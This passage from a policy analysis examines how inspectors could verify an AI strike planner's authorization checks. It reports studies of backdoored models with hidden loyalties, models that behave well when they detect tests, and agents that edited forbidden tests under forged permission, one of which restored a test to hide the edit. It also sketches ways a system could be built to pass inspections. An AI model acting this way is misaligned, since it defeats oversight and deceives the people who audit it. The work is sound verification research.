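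| Level | What the auditors knew | Highest detection rate for any model and technique |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the circumstances that activated the loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the name of the politician | 17% |
| 5 | All of the above | Reported separately, because little was left to discover |

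Knowing when the loyalty became active didn't help these auditors without the politician's name. The 17 percent was five of the 30 replies that the 7-billion-weight model gave to the auditors' direct questions. On three other models of that size, whose training data contained a smaller share of poisoned examples, no technique at level 4 found the loyalty in more than 3 percent of replies.

These samples are small. No detections in 30 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 percent, so a longer audit might have succeeded at the lower levels. State A would also start at about level 4, since the ruler's name is publicly known. If each reply had a 17 percent chance of revealing the loyalty, 17 independent replies would have a more than 95 percent chance of revealing it at least once. At 3 percent per reply, the inspectors would need about 100 replies for the same probability.

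They would still have to tell true admissions from false ones, because models questioned this way often invent hidden objectives to satisfy the questioner. An AI judge flagged 106 replies in the static tests, but the researchers read them and found that only 71 were real admissions. After this check, the static tests raised no false alarms on the untampered Qwen models.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations with a model, and ran it 20 times for each model and level. At the first four levels, its scores barely distinguished the disloyal models from the originals. At level 5, people who read the transcripts found the loyal behavior in 40, 50 and 40 percent of conversations with the small, medium and large models. The original 1.5-billion-weight model, which had no loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent. An inspector who saw only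 the disloyal small model's 40 percent might have accused its owner on evidence that a model with no loyalty would also have produced.

Testing other names as controls helps with this. The researchers repeated the level 5 static test on the 7-billion-weight model with the names of four other politicians. The model showed loyalty in 18 percent of replies about the politician it was loyal to, and appeared to in 4 to 8 percent of replies about the others. State A could send the same improper order in the names of the ruler, a retired general and an invented minister, and compare the replies. Unlike a comparison with an untampered version of the model, this doesn't require State B to hand over anything else.

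The number of combinations grows quickly, though. With 50 suspects, 200 possible circumstances and 20 conversations for each combination, State A would need 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider this kind of brute-force search prohibitively expensive. A state could probably afford it, but the money would be wasted if the right circumstance wasn't among the 200.

State B's override might be easier or harder to find than these loyalties. The models were small compared with leading commercial ones, and they advised members of the public, whereas a strike planner either releases an order or doesn't, so the inspectors wouldn't need a confession. But Lamerton and Roger's loyalty was rather unreliable outside the conversations it was designed for, and they expect a well-resourced attacker could fix this. They had more success screening the training data, and they suggest white-box methods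 might also do better, but black-box inspectors would have access to neither the training data nor the model's internals.

### Do models respect limits in command roles?

Even a model with no hidden override might act without permission when a situation seems desperate. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that AI companies mostly evaluate their models in controlled, static settings, which reveal little about how a model behaves in a hierarchy under time pressure.

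An early study, *Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that simulated agents sometimes launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the 12 models in the study also acted catastrophically and deceptively without being told to, and better reasoning didn't reduce these risks.

Those models are now old, and State B would presumably train its planner to respect the limit instead of relying on a general-purpose model role-playing as one. Even so, State A shouldn't assume that a more capable planner will be more obedient.

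The newer nuclear simulations test judgment more than obedience. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. In the escalation scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 to 23 percent across models. Whether a model recommends escalation or restraint may not predict whether it would wait for authorization before acting.

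In a study by Jensen and colleagues, three of eight models chose nuclear options more often after the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike. Seven of the eight chose those options most often when advising North Korea. State A's inspectors should therefore send each improper order both with and without emergency language, and use the real names of State B and its adversaries, because a test that uses an invented country could give a different result.

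The best recent evidence about forged permission comes from software repair. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave agents a real bug to fix in a project where one test contradicted itself, so no honest repair could pass. The instructions prohibited editing the test. In some runs, a message in the task claimed that the human in charge had allowed a one-time exception, but the message was unauthenticated and the prohibition remained in force.

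Zhang's results add up to 150 runs without the forged permission, and no agent edited the test in any of them. In some of these runs, the agent had read that another agent had edited the test and gone unpunished. In the 52 runs with the forged permission, agents edited the test three times. GPT-5.6 Sol did it twice, Gemini 3.8 Flash once and Claude Fable 5.1 never. Agents broke the rule only when given a false claim of authority, which is a good reason to include many forged approvals in State A's test.

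There were too few runs to rank the models. Fable had no violations in 20 runs with the forged permission, but that is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 15 percent, and all the runs reused the same seven repair tasks. Both of Sol's violations came in the seven runs where it had a full set of programming tools. In seven runs with more limited tools, it could still have edited the test but never did. Zhang does not conclude that convenience caused the violations, because the full set also made the agent more capable in other ways. Still, State A should run its test with the same tools that the planner has in the command center.

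Gemini's violation shows why inspectors need to watch the system as it acts. The agent edited the forbidden test and restored it on its next turn, so the final files looked untouched. Zhang caught it because the experiment recorded every change. If State B's planner sent a strike order and canceled it a minute later, the log might end with no order in force, but a launch unit could already have acted.

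The wording of the standing instructions also affected whether Fable reported an attempt. Under strict instructions that didn't say what to do about a contradictory test, it reported the problem to a human in all 13 runs with the forged permission. Under instructions that told it to stop if it found a flawed test, it reported the problem in none of seven. It obeyed the rule under both sets of instructions. But a planner that quietly rejects a colonel's forged order is much less useful to State B than one that also warns the general staff, so inspectors should check that warnings arrive.

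Civilian tests suggest that written rules alone don't reliably constrain AI agents. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a 2026 post by the developers of a test platform for European law, compares agents' actions with their makers' usage policies. The agents violated those policies at rates from 2 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79 percent for Grok 4.3, and 9 of 16 did so in most runs. The developers have a platform to promote, and privacy law is very different from launch orders. But the range suggests that a result for one model is very weak evidence about another, so State A would need to test State B's own model.

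A would-be usurper might also never send anything that looks like a strike order. *The Dictatorship Eval*, a post in the newsletter Free Systems, describes a March 2026 test of five models on 138 scenarios about authoritarian projects. Three of the models resisted many direct requests, but all five mostly complied at the hardest level, where the request was a harmless-looking coding task in a project whose files openly served an authoritarian purpose. An aide to State B's ruler could similarly ask the planner for a fuel plan, a flight route and a correctly formatted message, and put the strike together himself. Inspectors should include such sequences of requests in their tests and agree with State B in advance which step should require approval.

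### When the system recognizes a test

All these results assume that the system treats test orders like real ones. It may not, because the two can differ in many small ways. The coordinates may be too round, the unit names may be out of date, or an order for a major strike may arrive on a day with no other military traffic. A model that can detect such clues has evaluation awareness, and it may be more careful with orders it identifies as tests.

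A large test can provide much less evidence than it appears to if the model recognizes tests. Suppose the model recognizes 90 percent of the inspectors' orders as tests and correctly refuses all of those. Only 300 of 3,000 trials then provide evidence about real orders, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. If the model recognizes every test, the inspectors learn nothing about real orders. Their results look the same whether the model recognizes none, 90 percent, or all of the tests.

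The setting of a test can change its result. Zhang cites 2026 research at Anthropic showing that an audit of a coding agent can elicit materially different behavior when the agent has access to repositories, tools and other resources from real use. In Zhang's own experiment, Gemini often treated news that another agent had broken the rule as a trap or an attempt to manipulate it. Such suspicion is sensible in a well-defended system, but a planner that flags anything odd may reject an inspector's clumsy forgeries more reliably than a skilled forgery by someone inside the general staff.

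A model could conceal its behavior without anyone intending it to. If State B's engineers reward it for passing their tests, it may learn to behave well whenever something looks like a test. State B's government would then be misled too. It would have good reason to want the truth, and it could cooperate fully with the inspectors, including by giving them real data and letting them test at odd hours.

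State B could also build the system to pass the tests, which wouldn't require a clever model. The program that delivers orders could add an extra space to every message in live operation and leave it out during inspections. A model trained to enforce the rule only when the space is missing would pass any number of tests, however realistic their content. Inspectors might expose this trick by hashing and reading the configuration, but State B could instead use a cue that occurs naturally, such as a serial number found only in the real command center.

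Lamerton and Roger trained models to show a loyalty only under certain conditions, including evidence that the situation was real and that the user wasn't a researcher probing the model. The three models with less poisoned training data showed the loyalty in 56 to 65 percent of the conversations designed to activate it, but in only 3 of 300 automated audits. The researchers think their training produced an especially narrow behavior, so suspicion of auditors may not explain the gap, but an inspector could miss the loyalty either way.

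State A can look for evaluation awareness by sending matched orders in two styles. Suppose inspectors send 1,000 improper orders that are obviously tests and 1,000 that closely imitate State B's real traffic. If the system releases none of the obvious tests but 12 of the realistic orders, it is probably responding to the difference in style, though the result wouldn't show whether State B planned this. If it releases none of either, the system may be sound, or it may have recognized both sets as tests.

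Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so inspectors could also search that text for remarks about being tested. Such a remark would be useful evidence, but its absence would prove little. Zhang warns that reasoning traces don't establish whether a model is sincere or what its hidden goals are. They are even weaker evidence if State B trained the model, since State B could have trained the reasoning to look innocent.

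### What better tests would ask of State B

Unannounced tests would take away State B's chance to prepare. Inspectors would insert improper orders into the command system at times they chose, mixed in with real work. State B would have to let its rival put strike orders into its live command network, where carrying one out by mistake could kill people. It could block test orders at a final gate by attaching a mark that only the gate can read. But the states would have to ensure that the mark never reached the model, and State A would have to trust a gate that treats test orders differently from real ones.

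A safer version uses a duplicate of the command system, with simulated launch units that send back the usual acknowledgments. State B's own officers could insert the orders, which State A would choose at random an hour beforehand. State B would then learn of each order too late to retrain the model for it. State B could still tell the model that it was running in the duplicate, so inspectors would have to check that every input matched what the real system receives.

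To write realistic test orders, State A's experts would need to know State B's message formats, unit names, usual sequence of approvals and the kind of intelligence that comes before a strike, which would reveal how State B fights. State B's officers could instead write the orders from State A's general instructions, such as "an approval that expired yesterday," but then State B would know the test in advance. The jointly watched data center would allow a compromise. State B's secret material would stay inside the center, where a program that both states had examined would insert it into State A's secret templates and report only how many orders passed.

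State B's logs could make the test more realistic still. Inspectors would take the orders the system handled last year and run them again, changing one thing in each, such as removing the general staff's approval. Because the orders were real, they contain the small details that an outsider would get wrong. If the system handled 400 strike orders last year and the inspectors made five altered versions of each, they would have 2,000 trials but only 400 distinct situations. If the system refused every one, the inspectors could in the worst case conclude only that the failure rate is below 0.75 percent for orders like last year's.

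Replay has practical difficulties. If the inspectors remove an approval, they also have to remove every later message that mentions it, or the system will detect the inconsistency. They have to set the clock back too, since an order dated last March would be an obvious test in November. A replay also works only until the system makes a decision that differs from the logged one, because the log doesn't contain what would have happened next. And State B would have to bring a year of its war planning to a building that its rival helps run. A peaceful year might contain no real strike orders, only exercises, and a system built to be strict during exercises would refuse every altered order, however it treated real ones.

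## Ways of giving orders that bypass the inspected system

Suppose State B's strike planner passes every inspection and test. It is the declared model, it has no hidden trigger, and it refuses every order that lacks a valid approval from either office. State A still doesn't know whether State B can launch its missiles without the planner.

State B can quickly show inspectors its gate, but it can't show them that orders have no other route to the AI. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. Inspectors usually handle it by starting from what a state has declared, searching separately for omissions, and tracking a scarce input that any large violation would need. But an override path may need very little of any scarce input, so tracking one might not reveal it.

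### Five routes around the check

State B could have good reasons to keep a second planner. A backup headquarters needs one, engineers need a copy for testing, and a cautious military keeps the old version in case the new one fails. If any of these extra planners can send messages to the launch units, an order can take effect without reaching the inspected planner.

A second planner is much harder to find than a secret training project. For large AI projects, Baker and colleagues want inspectors to account for all the work in known data centers and search for hidden ones. Suppose State B owns a million AI chips and inspectors can account for 99.9 percent of them. The missing 1,000 would be too few for a large project, but they could run ten copies of a planner that needs 100 chips. State A would do better to start from the launchers, since a second planner can't fire anything without a link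 to them. Inspectors could look for extra links, another building that receives the same intelligence, and replies from launch units that match no logged order.

Manual control may be the route State B is least willing to give up. Crews need it when the software fails, and technicians have to test and disarm weapons without asking an AI. But a check inside the planner has no effect on a control panel at the launch site. Panels, radios and trained crews are at least easier to find than a file. State B could also put a gate in each launcher, so that manual orders needed both signatures too, but inspectors would then have to examine hundreds of gates instead of one.

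An emergency credential is a key or code that releases an order when one of the usual approvals is unavailable. Most organizations have something similar in case an official loses a key or an office burns down. An order released this way passes through the declared gate, so inspectors who trace the cables will find nothing wrong. The evidence would be an extra entry in the credential list, a rule that lowers the number of approvals required, or a logged order that took effect with only one approval.

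An update installed after an inspection can make the inspectors' report obsolete. State B will need updates to fix security holes and keep up with changes in its enemies' radar, and any update could also remove the authorization check. Inspectors could detect that the software had changed if they kept comparing its hash with the one recorded at the inspection.

Some weapons have to act without a communications link, because an enemy will jam their radios or because, like submarines, they stay silent to avoid detection. If both offices approved a particular target before the weapon lost contact, it is carrying out an authorized order. It becomes an override path if it can pick a new target or begin an attack on its own. Inspectors could look for test flights in which the weapon attacked without a link, and for records it brought back.

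### Why emergency overrides are hard to ban

If State B can't fire without two signatures, an enemy can prevent it from firing by destroying one of the offices that sign. Nuclear states have faced this problem for decades, and some have arranged for their weapons to remain usable if their leaders are dead or out of contact.

President Eisenhower approved instructions in late 1959 that let top American commanders use nuclear weapons in specified emergencies without asking him first, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). This predelegation stayed secret for almost four decades. Burr (2001), who published the instructions for the Archive, dates Eisenhower's first decisions on it to the mid-1950s.

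An override meant for nuclear war can become available during an ordinary radio failure. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported that one condition in the 1959 instructions was that "immediate communications have become impossible" between the president and defense officials. The American commander in the Pacific reportedly had this authority for part of every day, because his headquarters in Hawaii regularly lost contact with Washington. He passed it on to subordinates, whose ships and bases regularly lost contact with Hawaii.

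Even the published documents have gaps. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* contains instructions from the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the head of the Strategic Air Command. One clause covers a confirmed nuclear attack on the United States after which he can't reach the Joint Chiefs, but censors removed what he should then do.

The president approved predelegation, and the Defense and State Departments drafted the instructions for it. State B's officials might likewise consider an emergency override part of the lawful chain of command and see no dishonesty in omitting it from a declaration about normal operations.

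North Korea has published at least an outline of its arrangements. Its 2022 nuclear law provided that "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under an existing plan if an attack endangered the leader's command, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. The revised constitution sets out a less automatic arrangement, in which Kim Jong Un can delegate a nuclear counterstrike to the Nuclear Forces Command in a crisis, according to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026). 38 North thinks this probably puts existing plans into law rather than changing them.

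The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) suggests that the purpose may be to discourage South Korea and the United States from trying to kill the leadership. Such a threat works only if the enemy knows about it, so a state has a reason to reveal that it has an override. State A is also partly responsible for its own problem, because the better it becomes at destroying headquarters, the more State B needs a way to fire without them. If State B agreed to ban overrides under those conditions, State A would have good reason to doubt that State B had complied.

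### Declaring the override

State B could instead declare one emergency override, explain when it works, and log every use. Inspectors could then check which keys open it, put a seal on it, and test whether using it sends an alarm to both offices. If they found a second, undeclared override, State B couldn't easily dismiss it as a routine precaution that nobody thought to mention.

Inspectors can therefore verify a declared override more easily than a claim that none exists, but they still have to search for others, and the declaration doesn't shorten that search. Logging also works worst when communications have failed, which is the situation the override is for. State A won't receive an alarm then, and it can't tell a real failure from one that the ruler has arranged. State B could make the override wait half an hour so that either office could cancel it, but a missile from another continent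 can arrive in about that time.

State B may be able to reduce its need for an exception by holding spare keys. Harack and colleagues make a relevant point about licenses for AI chips. If every keyholder must approve, each one has a veto, and destroying a single key blocks all future approvals. Suppose the defense ministry and the general staff each keep one key at one site, and each site has a 50 percent chance of surviving an attack. Both keys survive only 25 percent of the time. If each institution keeps copies at three separate sites, and their chances are independent, the figure is:

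(1 − 0.5³)² ≈ 77 percent

The rule still requires one approval from each institution, so nobody has to override it. But the spare keys increase the number of pairs that can release an order from one to nine, and a usurper needs to capture only one pair. State A would also have to know who controls the spares.

### AI inside the weapons

A check at headquarters is of little use if the weapon will accept orders from elsewhere, so State A would want to inspect the weapons too. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules about AI in weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. Their rating covers such rules generally, but the reasons for it apply to State B.

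The main reason is secrecy. Almost any detail of a weapon's design might help an enemy build a countermeasure, so a state has more to lose from an inspection of its drones than of its data centers. Mobile weapons are also hard to keep under observation, and their owner can change the software after the inspectors leave. Harack and colleagues consider four ways to deal with these problems.

One approach is to show that the AI has no access to the firing mechanism. Mittelsteadt (2021) develops a version of this in *AI Verification*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He observes that inspectors don't need to read the software for all of a drone's subsystems, such as navigation, communications and weapons release. States would open only the critical ones, which he calls verification zones. Everything else would be a quarantine zone, which inspectors would leave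 closed and assume was under AI control.

A short program between the zones would serve as a checkpoint, controlling which instructions may enter. It might let a navigation AI send target coordinates but not the command to fire. Inspectors would read the checkpoint's code and trace every permitted command to its source. In State B's weapons, the checkpoint could also require signatures from both offices.

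This is probably the most useful idea for State A, because it would have to verify a small program rather than a model's behavior. Mittelsteadt warns that many existing systems are too interconnected to divide this way, and that opening part of a weapon to inspectors makes it easier to hack. Harack and colleagues add that an automated system elsewhere could send the firing command by radio. Needing to stay in contact would limit the weapon's range, but it would still fire on a machine's decision. Signatures at the checkpoint would help only if people controlled the signing keys.

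Mittelsteadt also suggests looking for specialized AI chips. A weapons-release subsystem that has no AI chip and no connection to one is probably free of AI control, although ordinary processors can run smaller models. Harack and colleagues' second approach, which is similar, would limit a weapon's computing power, memory or electricity so that it couldn't operate autonomously. State A would learn little about authorization from either method, because even a launcher with a very simple computer can obey an order from the wrong person.

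The next approach is to approve a model and then prove that the weapon contains it. Harack and colleagues' most ambitious version ties the device to one model permanently:

1. Engineers seal the chip in an enclosure whose exact physical properties serve as a secret key. Even slight damage to the enclosure destroys the key.
2. They load the approved model and encrypt it with that key, so it can't run on another device.
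3. They blow tiny fuses inside the chip, which prevents anyone from installing another model.

Harack and colleagues call this speculative. They don't know whether the enclosure would survive normal military use, since a hard landing could deform it and disable the weapon. State B also couldn't update the model, even to fix a serious error. A less drastic method would let the device encrypt the model and later prove which model it held, perhaps even from wreckage. They think several years of focused work might produce the necessary hardware, but they are very uncertain whether it is feasible.

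State B could still change some settings even if the model were permanently installed. If the weapon stored its list of accepted credentials outside the sealed chip, a technician could replace the general staff's key without touching the model. To prevent this, the seal would have to cover the list as well, but then State B couldn't replace a stolen key.

The remaining approach is to check how State B uses the weapon. A chip could enforce simple rules and shut down if someone broke them, much as consumer satellite-navigation receivers stop working at speeds and altitudes suitable for missiles. Militaries are unlikely to welcome a weapon that may switch itself off in battle. The alternative is to let the weapon work and keep a record of its use to check later.

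### A record of who ordered each attack

The best-developed proposal for such records came from Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They wanted a treaty that would ban weapons from choosing and attacking targets by themselves but allow remotely controlled ones. They recognized that the difference might be a single software switch. Proving that no autonomous option existed would be "virtually impossible," and states wouldn't tolerate the attempt, so they proposed evidence that a person had ordered each attack:

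1. An operator and a commander each have a physical key containing an identity code. The weapon doesn't work without the keys.
2. The operator's console records what he sees, the commands he gives, the identity codes, and video of his hands and screen.
3. When he orders an attack, a "glass box" hashes the last part of this record and stores the hash with the time. The name refers to the box's published hardware and software. The state keeps the record itself.
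4. The box sends the hash and time to another glass box on the weapon, which detects the shot and records when it happened.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organization visit periodically, test the boxes and copy the hashes.
6. If an attack looks suspicious, the organization asks the state for the record and compares it with the hash.

If the console recorded an order at 14:03:10 and the weapon fired at 14:03:12, the times are consistent with a human order. If the weapon fired at 14:03:05, the order can't have caused the shot. The state can't rewrite the record afterwards, because the altered record would no longer match the hash. Someone who stole the organization's whole database would get only meaningless strings of characters.

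The records would show State A that someone with the right keys had given an order, but Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove who that person was. Their treaty also requires less than State B has declared, because one operator and one commander are enough, and they may be the same person. A ruler at the console could therefore give the order with his own key and leave a record that fully met the treaty's requirements. State B could partly fix this by adding both offices' signatures to the record, so that the organization could check who had approved the attack as well as who carried it out.

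Video of an operator's hands also can't show whether he made a decision. Gubrud and Altmann ask whether saying "go" to a target that a machine chose counts as selecting it. They would require a deliberate action at each step and a commander who can judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment. An officer who approves whatever the planner recommends would leave much the same record as one who thinks carefully about each strike.

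Disconnected weapons are a bigger problem. The weapon's box has to receive the hash over a radio link right after the order, so jamming could leave a lawful attack without a matching record. If the treaty treated every missing record as a violation, State B would have to stop using weapons that are out of contact, but if it accepted jamming as an excuse, State B could claim jamming whenever it liked. A drone that destroys itself on impact would probably destroy its box too. For weapons that stay out for months, Harack and colleagues doubt the full data would fit on board.

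The records also cover only the weapons and consoles that State B has registered. Gubrud and Altmann expect other evidence to expose secret autonomous weapons, because effective ones need extensive development and testing that would be hard to hide. Their follow-up, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, proposes combining the records with national intelligence and inspections of factories, test sites and bases, which should reveal any program large enough to be a serious strategic threat. But a secret override may not need such a program. A missile flies the same way whoever orders the launch, so State B would not need test flights to change whose orders the missile accepts.

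Finally, the evidence arrives late, if at all, because a state produces a record only after an attack and a formal request, which it may refuse. Harack and colleagues think verification could still deter some misuse even if it came years later. They suggest sending the hashes in daily or weekly bundles, so that the inspected state commits to its records early without revealing how many weapons it has in the field. Unless computers could check the full records privately, human reviewers would have to, and they would learn a good deal about how State B fights.

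### Reversal time and inspection intervals

Reversal time is the time State B needs to make a compliant system non-compliant. It is similar to what nuclear inspectors call breakout time, roughly how long a state would need to build a nuclear weapon. Harack and colleagues note that breakout time affects how often inspectors need to visit.

If State B knows when the next visit is, it can finish any change that takes less time than the gap between visits before inspectors arrive. Unannounced visits are better. The table gives the chance that inspectors arrive while State B is still making the change, assuming one visit on a random day in each period. The reversal times are invented for illustration.

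| Change | Reversal time | Chance with one visit a year | Chance with one visit a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the standing instructions | 1 hour | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Load another model throughout the command center | 1 day | 0.3% | 3% |
| Replace sealed chips in every launcher | 60 days | 16% | Nearly 100% |

A yearly visit therefore barely constrains a setting that State B can reverse in an hour, and monthly visits are hardly better. Inspectors might discover the change on a later visit, but State B could have used it by then.

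State A also needs time to react. Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defense secretary, who thought verification should detect any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheater its benefit. For State B's system, that means:

reversal time > time to detect the change + time to respond

Continuous monitoring shortens the time to detect a change. Mittelsteadt imagines a device that regularly hashes a weapon's software and broadcasts the result. If the device reported every hour and State A needed a day to put its forces on alert, State A could be ready before the end of any change that took more than 25 hours. It would have almost two months' warning of the chip replacement, but it might learn about the edited instructions when the missiles were already in the air. Monitoring therefore helps most when State B has also made its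 system slow to change.

Mittelsteadt's other idea for continuous monitoring is a sensor that picks up the faint radio emissions of a working computer. It would learn the normal pattern and report any departure from it. He cites research in which a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time. The method would still need testing on AI models. Aging circuits, power lines and jamming equipment also alter the emissions. The sensor might also miss a replaced credential, since the same program would be running with a different key. Mittelsteadt's remaining suggestion is to give inspectors a scrambled but working copy of the code to compare at each visit. In 2021, when he wrote, experts could unscramble such code with about a day's work.

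Continuous monitoring suits a command center better than a weapon. A server in a known building can answer an hourly message without revealing much, but a submarine that broadcasts a hash every hour reveals its position. State B could have submarines report when they return to port, but then State A wouldn't learn about a change until the patrol ended.

State B could lengthen the reversal time by moving the check into hardware. If the launchers fired only after two physical key readers had approved an order, State B would have to rebuild equipment at every site to remove the check. Similarly, putting a warhead back on a missile takes longer than changing the missile's target back. But hardware checks would also slow legitimate repairs, and a military that discovers a dangerous fault in wartime won't want to wait 60 days to fix it.

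A declared emergency override has almost no reversal time, because State B built it for immediate use. More frequent inspections wouldn't change that. State A's protection would depend mainly on how many people must act together to use the override, and whether any of them would refuse.

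## Who counts as authorized, and what insiders can reveal

An authorization check enforces whatever rules it is given. Suppose State B has closed every override path and its planner never makes a mistake. If State B's law lets the ruler order a strike by himself, the planner will release his order, and inspectors will correctly report that the check worked. State A therefore has to study State B's law as well as its software. The United States and China show how much power the law can leave with one person.

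### A president acting alone

An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone's agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. He identifies himself with his unique codes, and officers then transmit the order and carry it out. They may question whether the order is legal, but this is more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. The procedure dates from the Cold War, and in a missile attack the president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

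Institutional authorization normally differs from one person's command, but the law makes them the same for the president's nuclear orders. An AI system that checked those orders would only have to confirm that the codes were the president's, so it would release a first strike even if every general opposed it. Consultation might also disappear if AI replaced the officers who now raise questions.

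Whether Congress could change this is disputed. The Congressional Research Service traces the power to the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. *All the King's Weapons*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), attributes it largely to policy tradition, which the National Security Council first put in writing in 1948 and which would be easier to change than the Constitution. But FAS's *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS* says it is unresolved whether Congress can limit the power at all. Some members have introduced bills that would bar a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war. A check that enforced such a law would have to determine whether an enemy had already used nuclear weapons, which is much harder to automate than checking a signature.

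The law on conventional war is less clear. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without a declaration. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours and to stop after 60 days without its approval, with up to 30 more days to withdraw. Presidents have disputed how far it binds them. The engineers of an AI planner would have to take a side in that dispute in advance, because they must decide whether it should obey a strike order approved by the president, but not by Congress, on day 100 of a conflict.

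### Rules the executive can rewrite

In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which sets policy for AI in the military and intelligence agencies. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, which it defines as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority to accomplish a lawful objective. An AI that followed this definition would obey the person at the top as long as his objective was lawful, but the definition doesn't specify who judges whether it is.

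The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of a military AI system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its summary *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets the memorandum as ending contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. A military has good reason to want this requirement, since a supplier could otherwise disable the system during a war. But Forethought counted restrictions enforced by suppliers among the few safeguards that a leader can't remove alone.

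The memorandum required the defense secretary to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed what it should change. The version to be updated, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), required approval from three senior officials for most weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, once before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions were mainly for defensive systems.

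This rule would give State A only limited assurance. The three officials, all in the executive branch, approve types of weapon rather than individual attacks. The deputy defense secretary can waive their review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on notification of such waivers, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, but notification alone doesn't give Congress the power to refuse one. The directive also excludes autonomous systems that aren't weapons, which might exempt a strike planner that only sends orders to other units. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that software that selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

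For safety, the directive requires the military to show, before fielding a weapon, that it can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. This helps if the weapon malfunctions, but it works against a foreign verifier because it also shortens the reversal time.

Outsiders may not learn when the rules change. The June memorandum has a classified annex. In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The latest public version dates from 2018. The new text describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, though the Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Even when a rule is public, its application may be secret. DefenseScoop's *After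 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials wouldn't say which weapons had gone through the directive's review.

The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command shows how much the executive can do without Congress. The president may create the command and notify Congress within 60 days, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate would still have to confirm its four-star commander, and some of the budget powers the Pentagon wants may need legislation. But *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a November memo in which the project's leaders wrote that if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

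### A chairman with two commissions

China's state constitution places the armed forces under a Central Military Commission and gives its chairman overall responsibility for the commission's work. On paper, the National People's Congress elects the chairman and can remove him, and it decides questions of war and peace. The Communist Party's constitution requires the Party's absolute leadership over the army and provides for a Party military commission, whose chairman has the same overall responsibility. In practice, the two commissions have the same members, and Xi Jinping chairs both.

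An AI system could require approval from both the state commission and the Party commission before releasing an order. Inspectors would see signatures from two institutions, but the same people would have given both approvals.

The two constitutions don't specify whether the chairman could order a nuclear strike over the objections of the other members. His overall responsibility suggests he could. If so, an AI that obeyed him alone might break no published rule. The National People's Congress is also unlikely to obstruct him. Constitutional amendments need two-thirds of its votes, and in 2018 it abolished the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to 2, with three abstentions.

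The American Congress is much more independent, and a president can't count on its consent, but he doesn't need it to order a nuclear strike. A perfectly compliant AI could therefore serve one person in either country.

### What State A would have to ask

Before State A could decide what State B's check was worth, it would need answers to several questions about the law and how it works in practice:

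1. Who issues and revokes credentials? The ruler might dismiss the chief of the general staff at nine o'clock and appoint a loyal successor whose key works by ten. Every order would still carry two genuine signatures. State A needs to know who else must approve a new key and how soon it starts working.
2. Who can amend or waive the rules? A ruler who can abolish the two-office requirement by decree doesn't need a secret override. A decree can take effect in minutes, while an act of parliament may take weeks, so the law has a reversal time just as the software does.
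3. Must another body consent, and could it refuse? State A should look for occasions when that body did refuse, and find out what happened to its members afterwards.
4. Would State A hear about a change? A secret annex could give the ruler an exception that no inspector ever reads.

State B could build some of the answers into the gate. The gate's software could ignore any new credential or rule until 30 days after both offices had signed it and State B had told State A. A ruler who dismissed a general would then have to wait a month before the successor could approve anything. But State B would also have to wait a month to replace a general killed in an attack, unless it had named deputies in advance. The delay also wouldn't stop the ruler from threatening the general instead of dismissing him.

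### Why a government might not look for loyalty to itself

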